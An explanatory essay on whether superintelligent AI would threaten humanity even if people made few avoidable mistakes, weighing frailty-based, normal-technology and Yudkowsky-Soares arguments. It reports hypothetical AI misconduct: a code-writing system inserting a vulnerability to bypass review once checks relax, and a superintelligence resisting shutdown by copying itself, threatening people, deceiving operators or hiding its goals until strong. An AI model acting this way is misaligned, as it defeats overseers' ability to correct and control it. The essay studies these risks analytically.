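# Would Superintelligent AI Threaten Humanity's Existence Even If People Made Few Mistakes?

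## The argument from human frailty and the question it leaves open

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, including planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether it would be dangerous and why. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who left Google in 2023 so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, thinks, like some others, that AI systems could escape human control and destroy humanity. Others think that any danger comes from the people who build, sell and use the machines, and that a more sensible humanity would have little to fear.

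The philosopher Toby Ord uses *existential risk* to mean a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Much of the writing on AI uses the term for extinction alone. If machines ran everything and kept people alive much as people keep animals in a reserve, humanity would survive but no longer decide anything, which would be an existential catastrophe only in Ord's sense. His broader sense is more useful for thinking about superintelligence, since the word "extinction" already covers the narrower one.

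An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. A program that is told to repair a website, tries something, checks the result and tries something else is clearly an agent, while one that translates a sentence barely counts. *Misalignment* occurs when an agent pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do.) Developers train a system to write code and reward it according to how many of its changes go live. The system acquires the goal of getting changes live, which is similar to writing good code but not the same. While people check its work closely, the two goals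 produce similar behaviour. Once the developers trust the system and check less, it inserts a vulnerability that later lets it publish code without review.

Some people expect far more capable systems to do far worse, based on two further claims. The first is that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence (the orthogonality thesis), and the second is that most goals give an agent reason to seek survival and resources (instrumental convergence). Nobody in the small case is malicious, but it is harder to say whether anybody made an avoidable mistake. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence depends on cases like this.

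### The argument in five steps

The view that only human failings make AI dangerous is common in interviews and opinion pieces, but hardly anyone had set it out as an argument with premises until Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues did so in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, November 2025). They call it the Argument from Human Frailty. They assembled it from remarks in the press and do not attribute the whole of it to any one person. One commentator had blamed many AI risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Another expected the problems of current AI to worsen gradually into disaster, without any superintelligence. Others worried that machines would do what people told them to do rather than what people should have told them to do, or that a rogue political actor would use AI maliciously. Hinton has also voiced that last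 worry, so the two camps overlap more than their public disputes suggest.

The article defines human frailties broadly, as the limitations people have because of their typical attributes. Some are physical, such as limited speed, strength, perception and stamina. Others are mental, such as patchy knowledge, faulty reasoning, bias and forgetfulness. Moral frailties include selfishness, pettiness, recklessness and weakness of will, and groups and organisations have collective frailties. These frailties do damage in the design, use and regulation of AI. Designers fail to foresee outcomes, handle training data carelessly, or fail to give the system the right values. Users grow complacent about what a system can do, or misuse it, by accident or on purpose. Regulators also lack foresight, and may put their party or themselves before the people they represent.

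With that in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing existential risk.
2. If it is, then people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant instances of human frailty.
3. So people can reduce existential risk from AI in that way. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. People have reasons to reduce those frailties anyway, whatever the truth about AI and existential risk.
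5. If 3 and 4 hold, then there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence or an AI takeover threatens humanity.

The conclusion is that there is, in fact, little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Few people would dispute that there are independent reasons to make engineers more careful and regulators more honest, and fields such as technology ethics exist for that purpose. The other claims in the list are open to challenge.

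### What goes wrong with it

The step from "there are other reasons to reduce frailty" to "there is little need to study takeover" is the easiest part of the argument to resist. A hospital has good reasons to make its staff wash their hands whichever virus arrives next winter, but that doesn't mean nobody should study the virus. Swoboda and colleagues raise two objections. First, people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which frailties matter most, which would make that study part of reducing frailty. Second, a defender of the argument would have to explain why the world cannot do both. Perhaps doing both would take too many resources, but someone would need to show that.

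Reducing human frailty also might not make us much safer, even if frailty is necessary for an AI catastrophe. Fire needs oxygen, but it still burns in a room with slightly less oxygen than usual. Similarly, if a humanity with none of the relevant frailties would be safe, it doesn't follow that one with somewhat less of them than today would be safer. How much each improvement would help depends on what the machines are like, and the argument is offered as a reason not to investigate that.

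Swoboda and colleagues raise the related concern that people may be unable to overcome their frailties far enough. They cite researchers who argue that people cannot adequately monitor or manage an AGI. They also observe that leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. This disagreement is weaker support for their concern than it may seem, because it shows that somebody is wrong at present but leaves open whether more research could settle the matter.

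The claim that frailty is *necessary* deserves the most attention because every later step in the argument depends on it. AI research goes on in many places at once. Several groups with no contact could each make an advance that is harmless alone but dangerous when combined with the others. AI systems could also carry out part of the research themselves. In either case, no single decision would have to show a frailty that anyone would call a problem.

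A defender can reply that the groups should have talked to each other, that whoever combined the advances should have looked at the risks first, and that whoever handed research over to machines was careless. Swoboda and colleagues grant that these replies have merit, but worry that a defender can always find one. Anyone who traces the decisions behind a technological disaster back far enough will find some human limitation. On those terms, the necessity claim holds for everything people make, so it is not informative about AI in particular. The defender can make it informative again by specifying which frailties matter and what would cure them, but the study of extreme scenarios may well then turn out to be part of the cure.

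They also remark in passing that AI may differ from most technologies in allowing no second attempt. If a superintelligence does pose existential risk, humanity probably gets one chance to respond well. This point matters more than any of the formal objections. Whether a superintelligence does pose such a risk is "an issue that the Argument from Human Frailty does not address".

That is correct, but easy to miss, because the argument seems to be about whether superintelligence is dangerous, while its conclusion is about budgets. Someone could believe that catastrophe requires human frailty, in the article's wide sense, and still not know whether a superintelligence would be safe in the hands of decent, competent and cooperative people, since they are slow and forgetful too. Someone who thought the argument worthless wouldn't know either.

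### Faults, limits and bodily needs

The difficulty arises because "frailty" is defined so broadly. The list of frailties includes both selfishness and limited speed, which have almost nothing in common for someone trying to prevent a disaster. It also includes failing to give an AI system the right values, even if no one alive could have succeeded. A misaligned superintelligence is therefore a case of human frailty by definition, and no evidence about the machine could show otherwise.

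It helps to distinguish three kinds of frailty. A *fault* is a frailty that people could have avoided, such as recklessness, malice, negligence or a failure to cooperate. A *limit* is a bound on what even the best people can know, compute or do. A *bodily need* is something that human life physically requires, such as air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. Someone who suffocates in a sealed room dies, in a sense, because human beings need oxygen, but an inquest would not normally give that as the explanation.

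If "frailty" means "fault", the necessity premise is that AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe unless somebody behaves in a way they could have avoided. This is a strong claim about the world, and it could be false. If true, it would be very good news, since people can work on their faults. If "frailty" also covers limits, the premise is much easier to believe, but the argument's next step fails because good conduct cannot remove a limit. If it covers bodily needs too, the premise is close to a tautology, at least for extinction, because a species that needed nothing from its surroundings would be extraordinarily hard to kill off. The triviality problem therefore applies only to this last reading. A defender who means only faults avoids it but has to argue for a substantial claim.

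Microscopes and computers both extended human limits. Extending the limits that matter for superintelligence would take research into how very capable systems behave and why, but the conclusion of the frailty argument is that such research needs few resources.

### A flaw that the tests did not reveal

An aviation accident shows how the answer changes with the reading. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. The pilots landed the plane, but one flight attendant died. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist Downer (2010) examined what the engineers had believed before the accident and what grounds they had for it.

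Boeing's designers knew that the metal skin would crack as it aged. They had divided it into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so a crack would open a small flap, let the pressure out and stop. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers were confident that no crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches between inspections. When they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, the skin flapped open safely. They pressurised and depressurised half a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks. Later they tested an old airframe, and it behaved as they had calculated.

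Unlike these fuselages, the Aloha aircraft, built in 1969, had badly bonded aluminium skin that had spent years in warm, salty air. Salt water had crept between the sheets, and microscopic cracks had formed along a row of rivets. The cracks then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to contain.

Whether human frailty caused the accident depends on what frailty means. Downer argues that the engineers were not at fault, because they relied on the best theory available, tested it seriously and satisfied the regulator. But frailty plainly did cause the accident if the word also covers human limits. A fully representative test would have had to reproduce every combination of climate, age and manufacturing defect on hundreds of aircraft over decades, and nobody knew in advance which combination would matter. Downer calls this kind of failure an epistemic accident, meaning one that comes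 from a false belief that people had good reasons to hold.

Safety researchers have long disagreed about how many disasters are unforeseeable. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters, found that unheeded warnings had preceded each one, and called them failures of foresight. The psychologist James Reason looked for the conditions that foster human error. Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, described how organisations gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. On all three accounts, somebody could in principle have seen the disaster coming. Charles Perrow made an exception for cases in which trivial failures in a complex system combine in a way that nobody could anticipate. Downer extends the exception to disasters caused by a single well-founded false belief. In these cases, apparent warnings may have been indistinguishable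 beforehand from the minor irregularities of any working machine.

Downer's reading of the Aloha accident is open to dispute. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme, which they called deficient. Aloha protested that it had complied with every federal requirement, and few or no sanctions followed. Downer takes this as a sign that the authorities did not really think the airline unusual. A reader who sides with the investigators will count the accident as one caused by faults.

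Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, concedes that any particular example of an epistemic accident is contestable. He makes a partial case for counting the 2011 Fukushima disaster as one, since the designers of the flood defences used the best seismology of their day, but adds in a note that there is a case against it. His main argument is one of principle. The features of the world that might matter to a test are potentially infinite, and testers can control only a finite number of them. They choose which ones by relying on theories about what matters, and those theories may contain the same error that the test should have exposed. Some failures will therefore occur even when people have done nothing wrong. This seems right, but it does not show how frequent such failures are, or that any of them could be large enough to end humanity.

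Downer's closest example in size is a disputed near miss. In the 1990s a German company altered a common soil bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. According to Elaine Ingham, who led a later study of it at an Oregon university, the US Environmental Protection Agency's first tests used sterile soil. Her group put the bacterium into living soil with wheat growing in it, and the wheat died within two weeks. Ingham told a New Zealand commission that field trials might have spread the organism around the world. Her critics pointed out that the agency had never formally approved any field trials, and she withdrew that claim and acknowledged that her fears went beyond what she had observed. Downer finds it difficult to say who would have been at fault had the worst happened, since the scientists would have performed every required test. He may be right, but testing a soil organism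 in sterile soil looks more avoidable than anything Boeing did.

After the Aloha accident, investigators had the wreckage to study, engineers revised their understanding of metal fatigue, and nothing like it has happened since. Downer attributes the remarkable safety of modern airliners to this process, repeated over tens of millions of flights with aircraft that closely resemble each other. The method is painful, and people must survive to apply the lesson. If they get only one attempt at superintelligence, they can't use this method for the failure that matters most.

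### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead group AI risks by abstract features, such as which party, if any, has bad intent, because developers need different defenses against a hostile user than against a hostile system. The first three columns below follow their scheme. The last is inferred from the definition of a fault.

| Area | What happens | Example | Effect of removing avoidable human faults |
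|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user makes the system cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure | Nearly disappears, since malice is a fault |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | The system gives confident answers that it "knows" to be wrong, and they survive scrutiny | Depends on whether anyone knows how to prevent it |
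| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | A system in charge of a power grid burns out a line that needed maintenance | Shrinks with good engineering, though not to zero |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single agent at fault | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities | Shrinks as far as people can foresee the problem and coordinate |

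The areas overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment. In this scheme, "mistakes" refers only to the machine's mistakes. Human mistakes can contribute to the risks in any row of the table.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" to mean that the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it, for instance by examining the system's internal activity. The word does not imply that the system feels guilt. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so the harm counts as a mistake. Misalignment in this sense is a property of the system itself, so an inspector with good enough instruments could detect it without knowing who uses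 the system or why.

Misalignment may still be the developers' fault, since they made the machine. The plan traces misalignment to two sources. One is a flawed specification, where developers reward the wrong thing and the system delivers it, much as King Midas got exactly what he wished for. The other is a specification that fits several goals equally well during training, so that the system may learn an unintended goal that shows only in new circumstances. A flawed specification could count as the developers' fault or as a limit on what they can do. Shah and colleagues describe such flaws as very common and hard to avoid. They also treat misalignment as an open problem whose difficulty could fall anywhere between an easy extreme, where the methods developers already use are largely sufficient, and a hard one, where nobody can effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities.

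How hard it is to align a superintelligence is one of the things that could decide this dispute. If alignment is easy, a company that releases a misaligned superintelligence has been negligent, and the critics who blame people are right about that case. If it is very hard, a company could do everything humanly possible and still release the same machine. The events would look identical from outside. Nobody has yet established how hard alignment is, so observers couldn't tell whether the company was at fault or the task was beyond human ability.

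The plan is not meant to establish it for superintelligence. It covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. It addresses harm serious enough to hurt humanity significantly, a threshold well short of existential catastrophe. So it provides a vocabulary and a useful test for where blame might lie, but it does not estimate the danger.

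### Careful humanity

The distinction between faults and limits lets us test the critics' view. We can imagine a *careful humanity* whose faults are as small as possible, but whose limits and bodily needs, such as air to breathe, are the same as ours. Its companies do not race each other or cut corners. Its governments cooperate, its regulators are honest, and hardly anyone wants to use AI to hurt people. Its scientists are as good as human scientists can be, but they still cannot take in at a glance what a vast computer system is doing, and they can test only a small part of what it might do in future.

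Careful humanity still makes a few mistakes. An error in a long calculation counts as a fault if an ordinary check by a colleague would have caught it, and as a limit if no feasible amount of checking would have. Some cases will remain in dispute, as the Aloha accident has, but this distinction only has to separate the clear ones.

Imagining a humanity that makes few mistakes is useful, even though nobody expects one to exist, because the rival views have different implications for it. If the danger from superintelligence comes from human faults, it should more or less disappear when people are careful. If a serious danger remains, then making people more careful, however worthwhile, is not enough.

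Careful people could pass the test by refusing to build a superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues quote it when discussing the argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still intervene. Shah and colleagues accept that an AGI can't harm anyone if nobody builds it, but answer that the world would then lose its benefits. A defender of the frailty argument could go further and argue that building a superintelligence without knowing that it is safe is reckless. Since recklessness is a fault, any catastrophe must involve a fault, and the critics were right.

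This is hard to fault as practical reasoning, but to keep blaming people, the defender has to give up any suggestion that a superintelligence would be safe in good hands. If building one is reckless even for people who have done everything else right, then either the machine is dangerous or they cannot tell whether it is.

Two different probabilities are in play here. *Conditional risk* is the probability of an existential catastrophe given that somebody builds a superintelligence. *Total risk* also takes account of the chance that nobody ever does. Leaving aside catastrophes that lesser AI systems might cause,

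total risk = (probability that somebody builds a superintelligence) × (conditional risk).

The total risk can be very different from the conditional risk, as two invented cases show. Suppose a superintelligence would have a 50% chance of causing disaster if built, but people are so cautious that there is only a 1% chance of anyone building it. The total risk is 0.5%. Now suppose the conditional risk is only 5%, but people are 90% likely to build it. The total risk is 4.5%, nine times as high, although the superintelligence is a tenth as dangerous. A government deciding what to permit should care about the total risk. But whether superintelligence is itself a threat depends on the conditional risk, and a low total does not show that the conditional risk is low.

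Conditional risk depends on who builds the superintelligence and what they require first. A careful humanity would build only a design that had passed every check it knew how to make, so its superintelligences would be safer, on average, than those of a hasty humanity. For a careful humanity, the conditional risk is therefore the chance that a system passes all of those checks but is still dangerous.

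## The case that the danger comes from people

People who think that only human failings make AI dangerous would expect a careful humanity to be safe. Their main reason is that an AI system starts out with no power of its own, so even a superintelligence could do nothing unless people empowered it. Somebody has to build it, supply it with electricity, connect it to a network and put it in charge of something. If it then misbehaves, it can continue only if somebody leaves it running.

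Pinker's advice about the doomsday computer fits this view. In a passage from *Enlightenment Now* that Swoboda and colleagues quote, he describes the computer as "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof". At least three of those four properties sound like engineering decisions, since nobody has to give one machine control of everything, leave out the off switch, or lock the engineers out.

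### Power that people hand over

The familiar harms from AI fit this view. Governments can choose to track individuals with facial recognition, and anyone can choose to fake an event with an image generator. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues repurposed an AI system designed to find medicines so that it proposed chemical weapons. It produced thousands of candidates, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent.

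Some of the experts whom Swoboda and colleagues cite expect AI to amplify the effects of poor human decisions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell goes further and doubts that a superintelligence would be indifferent to human values.

The most detailed version of this argument comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023). They assume for the sake of argument that a superintelligence is possible, then identify three ways one species has wiped out another: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They argue that AI does not compete with us for resources because we supply its resources, that it cannot physically hunt us, and that its effect on the climate is up to us because people decide how many data centers to build and how to power them. They conclude that extinction by a rogue superintelligence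 is possible but extremely unlikely, and that flawed, not very intelligent AI in charge of nuclear weapons is more likely to kill millions.

They also reject the idea that cleverer species naturally eliminate stupider ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't determine which species survive. But it offers little comfort, because it also means that something can destroy most of the life around it without hunting, hating or even noticing it.

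Critics who think the danger comes from people complain that writers on existential risk neglect the role people play. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject in *AI going rogue?* and found many speculative claims about machine minds but little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They recommend studying how societies integrate AI, since any of the imagined futures would have to start there. Such a gap weakens a paper but doesn't show that its conclusion is false, because someone could fill in the missing steps and still be worried.

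### AI as a normal technology

The best-known recent version of this view is in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. They don't use "normal" to mean harmless or dull. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that "AI psychosis" among chatbot users surprised most observers, while some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not occurred.

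They mainly argue that a more capable AI system affects the world only after a long chain of events. Developers have to turn the model into a product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage can only happen so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Harm comes when people deploy AI, so people have many chances to shape or prevent it. Even an AI system that improved its own design would still be constrained, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it.

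Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without aligning it, by keeping a system's actions within bounds even if its goals are wrong. They think this doesn't "even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that technical progress on alignment is urgent. It also suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain the essay's popularity but doesn't show that it is wrong.

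A more serious difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly address superintelligence. They consider the concept incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that biology does not fix human ability, because people extend it with tools, including AI. They therefore compare a machine with trained people who have good machines of their own. They expect relatively few real-world tasks to be like chess, where AI far outperforms such people. If they are right, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may never exist, and the risk it would pose if it did is of no practical interest. If they are wrong, it matters a great deal whether limits outside an AI system would contain it when it is much more capable than the people who maintain them.

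Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, which is partly a description and partly advice. They also decline to predict what comes after the advanced but not superintelligent AI they describe. Their case is therefore strongest for the near future, and if people follow that advice.

### Checkpoints after a superintelligence exists

Richards and colleagues call the moments when people could step in *checkpoints*. Swoboda and colleagues turned the idea into an explicit argument: a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity, and people can intervene at each of them, so people can prevent the catastrophe. This works only if people notice that they have reached a checkpoint, agree to act, and have an effective action available. A careful humanity would be very good at agreeing, but it might be no better than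 we are at noticing checkpoints or having an effective action available.

Swoboda and colleagues think that most of the proposed checkpoints come too late, because the superintelligence already exists by then. One such checkpoint is its need for supplies. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognise that people provide its energy and chips, and so to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it could get resources without our help, for instance by trading on financial markets. Its dependence on human labour would also protect people only while that dependence lasted.

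A superintelligent AI would no longer need people if machines ran the whole economy, from the mines to the chip factories. Richards and colleagues think such an economy is a long way off, since robotics advances much more slowly than software, and they see each major step toward it as another chance to stop. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could manipulate the existing economy. That might bring it money and influence, but it's not clear that either would let it do without people.

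Weapons are another checkpoint. If governments start to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction, Richards and colleagues want everyone to raise the alarm and do everything possible to stop them. But Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone to grant it access, since it could break into military networks through flaws that nobody else had found. This reply is weaker if people are careful, because they could keep their weapons off any network or get rid of them.

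A superintelligence might instead persuade people to do the work. Richards and colleagues concede this and suggest handling it like email fraud, with training and protective software. These measures help against today's swindlers and chatbots, but they might not help much against a superintelligence, which by definition would be far better at deception than any human swindler. If the deception is good enough, careful people may be as easy to fool as anyone else.

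Finally, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was exterminating them and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would expect this and could copy itself to many places, make itself so essential to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos, or threaten anyone who tried to turn it off. By 2023 Schmidt was warning that AI posed an existential risk, although he was thinking of malicious people.

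Nearly all of these replies rest on the same argument: a superintelligence is better than people at everything relevant, so it would find a way around any obstacle. This is plausible but incomplete. A system much better than people at planning still might not be able to do everything it plans, just as the best chess player in the world can't win a game that nobody lets her start. How far superior intelligence could make up for a bad starting position depends on the machine and its surroundings, so neither side can settle the question by citing the definition of superintelligence.

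Critics of this argument also give too little weight to when people hand control to machines. People could automate the economy or connect their weapons to AI long before a superintelligence exists, or they could refuse to do either until they trusted the machines. Careful people would refuse, so a superintelligence would start with much less control than it would in a world where machines already ran everything.

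### The checkpoint before, and "don't build one"

Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build a superintelligence the most promising checkpoint, but they see two problems with relying on it. First, people might not recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, because new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and the tools for looking inside the models sometimes produce convincing but wrong explanations. Second, people might not cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined.

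Careful people might still fail to recognise a dangerous system, but they wouldn't refuse to stop. The laboratories' refusal in 2023 had much to do with competition, which is a failure to cooperate and therefore a fault. Failing to recognise danger may be a limit instead, but careful people could allow for it by stopping early. They wouldn't need to know exactly where the danger begins if they were willing to stop well short of it.

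Careful people could follow the advice not to build a superintelligence, and if they did, the total risk from superintelligence would fall to almost nothing. The risk if one were built would stay the same. If anything, people who give this advice concede the point in dispute, since there would be no reason to warn against building a harmless computer.

Pinker could fairly reply that he was warning only against a malevolent computer with no off switch, and that people can build other kinds. His advice would then work only if people can tell the kinds apart in advance. It also matters whether a machine with some of his four properties would try to gain the others. Engineers can choose not to make a machine all-powerful and tamperproof. But if most goals give an agent a reason to acquire power and avoid interference, a capable enough machine with the wrong goal might try to gain the properties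 it lacks.

### Why careful people might build one anyway

Richards and colleagues suggest that AI researchers do not really believe in the danger, because if they did, they would stop all AI research now. Since most of them carry on, the argument goes, they must at some level regard extinction as a remote possibility. This inference fails if a person can believe that a technology might well kill everyone and still have a sensible reason to build it.

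Bostrom (2026) offers such a reason in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and a superintelligence that went well might cure both. He therefore compares building one to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

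(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch, but meanwhile people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom's model assumes that everyone has a one-in-forty chance of dying each year before the launch. This is higher than the actual death rate, but it matches the 40 years that people have left on average. The table gives the delay that maximises life expectancy for some of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

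| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The risk that remains at the moment of launch is more telling than the delays. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate that the model assumes before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. It follows from Bostrom's formula that, wherever waiting is worthwhile, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

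(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and perfectly informed people who wanted only to live as long as possible would do safety work until the chance of killing everyone fell to about 19%, then accept that risk. If safety work removes 50% a year, they would wait until the chance fell to about 3%.

That conclusion is hard to accept, and Bostrom does not claim that anyone should act on it. The calculation counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. He notes that on a view that does count them, even very long delays can be worth it. Smaller changes to the assumptions can also alter the result. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and safety work achieves nothing, then at an initial risk of 50% the best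 choice is never to launch.

Someone who takes a wider view might still choose to launch, however. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He stressed that any such estimate is very speculative, but was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

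Careful people would have better reasons to wait than we do. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, countries might cheat on an agreement, research might move to less scrupulous developers, or governments might exempt their armed forces. Most of these are human failings, so careful people could pause for longer at less risk. They would still be mortal, though, and tens of millions of them would die during each year of delay. I see no reason to think they would all choose to wait forever.

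The view that the danger comes only from people has trouble explaining a disaster that follows a careful decision. Suppose that people study the risk for decades, reduce it as far as they can, agree to accept the remaining 3%, and are unlucky. If they were reckless, then so are surgeons, who also accept risks they cannot remove. The people in this case seem to have made a reasonable decision about a dangerous machine.

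### When the machine does what people want

The critics have a stronger case if the AI works as intended. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers future AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities and could dominate humanity. Such AI is aligned, in the paper's narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Misaligned AI may take control for itself, while aligned AI may give whoever operates it more power than anyone has ever had.

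Those operators could use the system to seize control covertly or to manipulate a population into accepting them as rulers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power. Spreading access more widely might not help, since any one operator could then try to subjugate everyone else. A misaligned system would endanger its operators as well as other people, but at least it couldn't reliably serve a would-be dictator. Once a system obeys its operators, other people's safety depends on what those operators are like.

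Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that developers face a tradeoff between the risks of misalignment and misuse, not a dilemma in which success and failure at alignment both lead to disaster. The severity of the tradeoff depends on the method of alignment and on the society that uses it. They argue that many current techniques and their foreseeable improvements plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although developers could in principle align a system without making misuse easier. They recommend making systems more robust, developing methods to control them and, above all, governing them well.

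In Binder's model, selfish people who value their own survival should accept a riskier launch than would be best for humanity. A technique that makes a launch somewhat safer could persuade them to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

In our world, the better developers become at making AI systems obey, the more depends on the character of the people who give the orders. This tradeoff is mild for a careful humanity, in which hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Such a humanity should align its AI systems as well as it can, though its operators might still give an obedient superintelligence a well-meant instruction without foreseeing the consequences.

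## The case that superintelligence is dangerous even in careful hands

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* added that a system with the wrong goal might behave well while it was weak and turn on people only when they could no longer stop it.

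The best-known version of the argument today is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares. They mean "anyone" to include careful people, because their argument does not depend on malice or haste. They argue that developers train AI systems rather than writing their goals directly, and that training shapes behaviour only in the situations it covers. A small difference between the goal a system learned and the goal people intended would then do more harm as the system grew more capable. The first time the difference was large enough to be fatal, people might have no chance to correct it.

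### Goals that nobody writes

A programmer can usually fix a conventional program by finding and changing the faulty line. Today's AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers called weights. Developers do not set these by hand. They choose tasks and a way of scoring the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the scores. The resulting system does well, but developers mostly cannot tell why by reading the weights. They had no faulty line of code to delete when one chatbot threatened a *New York Times* reporter and another called itself "MechaHitler".

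Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same procedure to give AI systems goals. A system that tries to achieve things, and tries again when something fails, scores better on many tasks, so training favours it. But the scores depend only on what the system does, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training, as with the code-writing system in Google DeepMind's example. Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that a superintelligence trained this way would have goals that match human values.

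The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. Many goals may fit the training, but that doesn't mean training is equally likely to produce each of them. Developers choose the examples, and a system that learned from human writing and human approval might end up with goals close to human ones. The rest of the argument still works with the weaker claim that developers who see only the system's behaviour cannot tell how close its goals are.

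Training also leaves out the situations that matter most. Developers can't teach a system not to kill its operators by giving it real opportunities to do so and penalizing it each time it succeeds. In a 2022 essay, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky concluded that developers have to train a system where its mistakes are survivable, then rely on what it learned there to hold where its mistakes could kill everyone. The book's online supplement, part of which appears in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, calls the first set of conditions Before, when the system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and the second After, when it could kill everyone if it preferred to.

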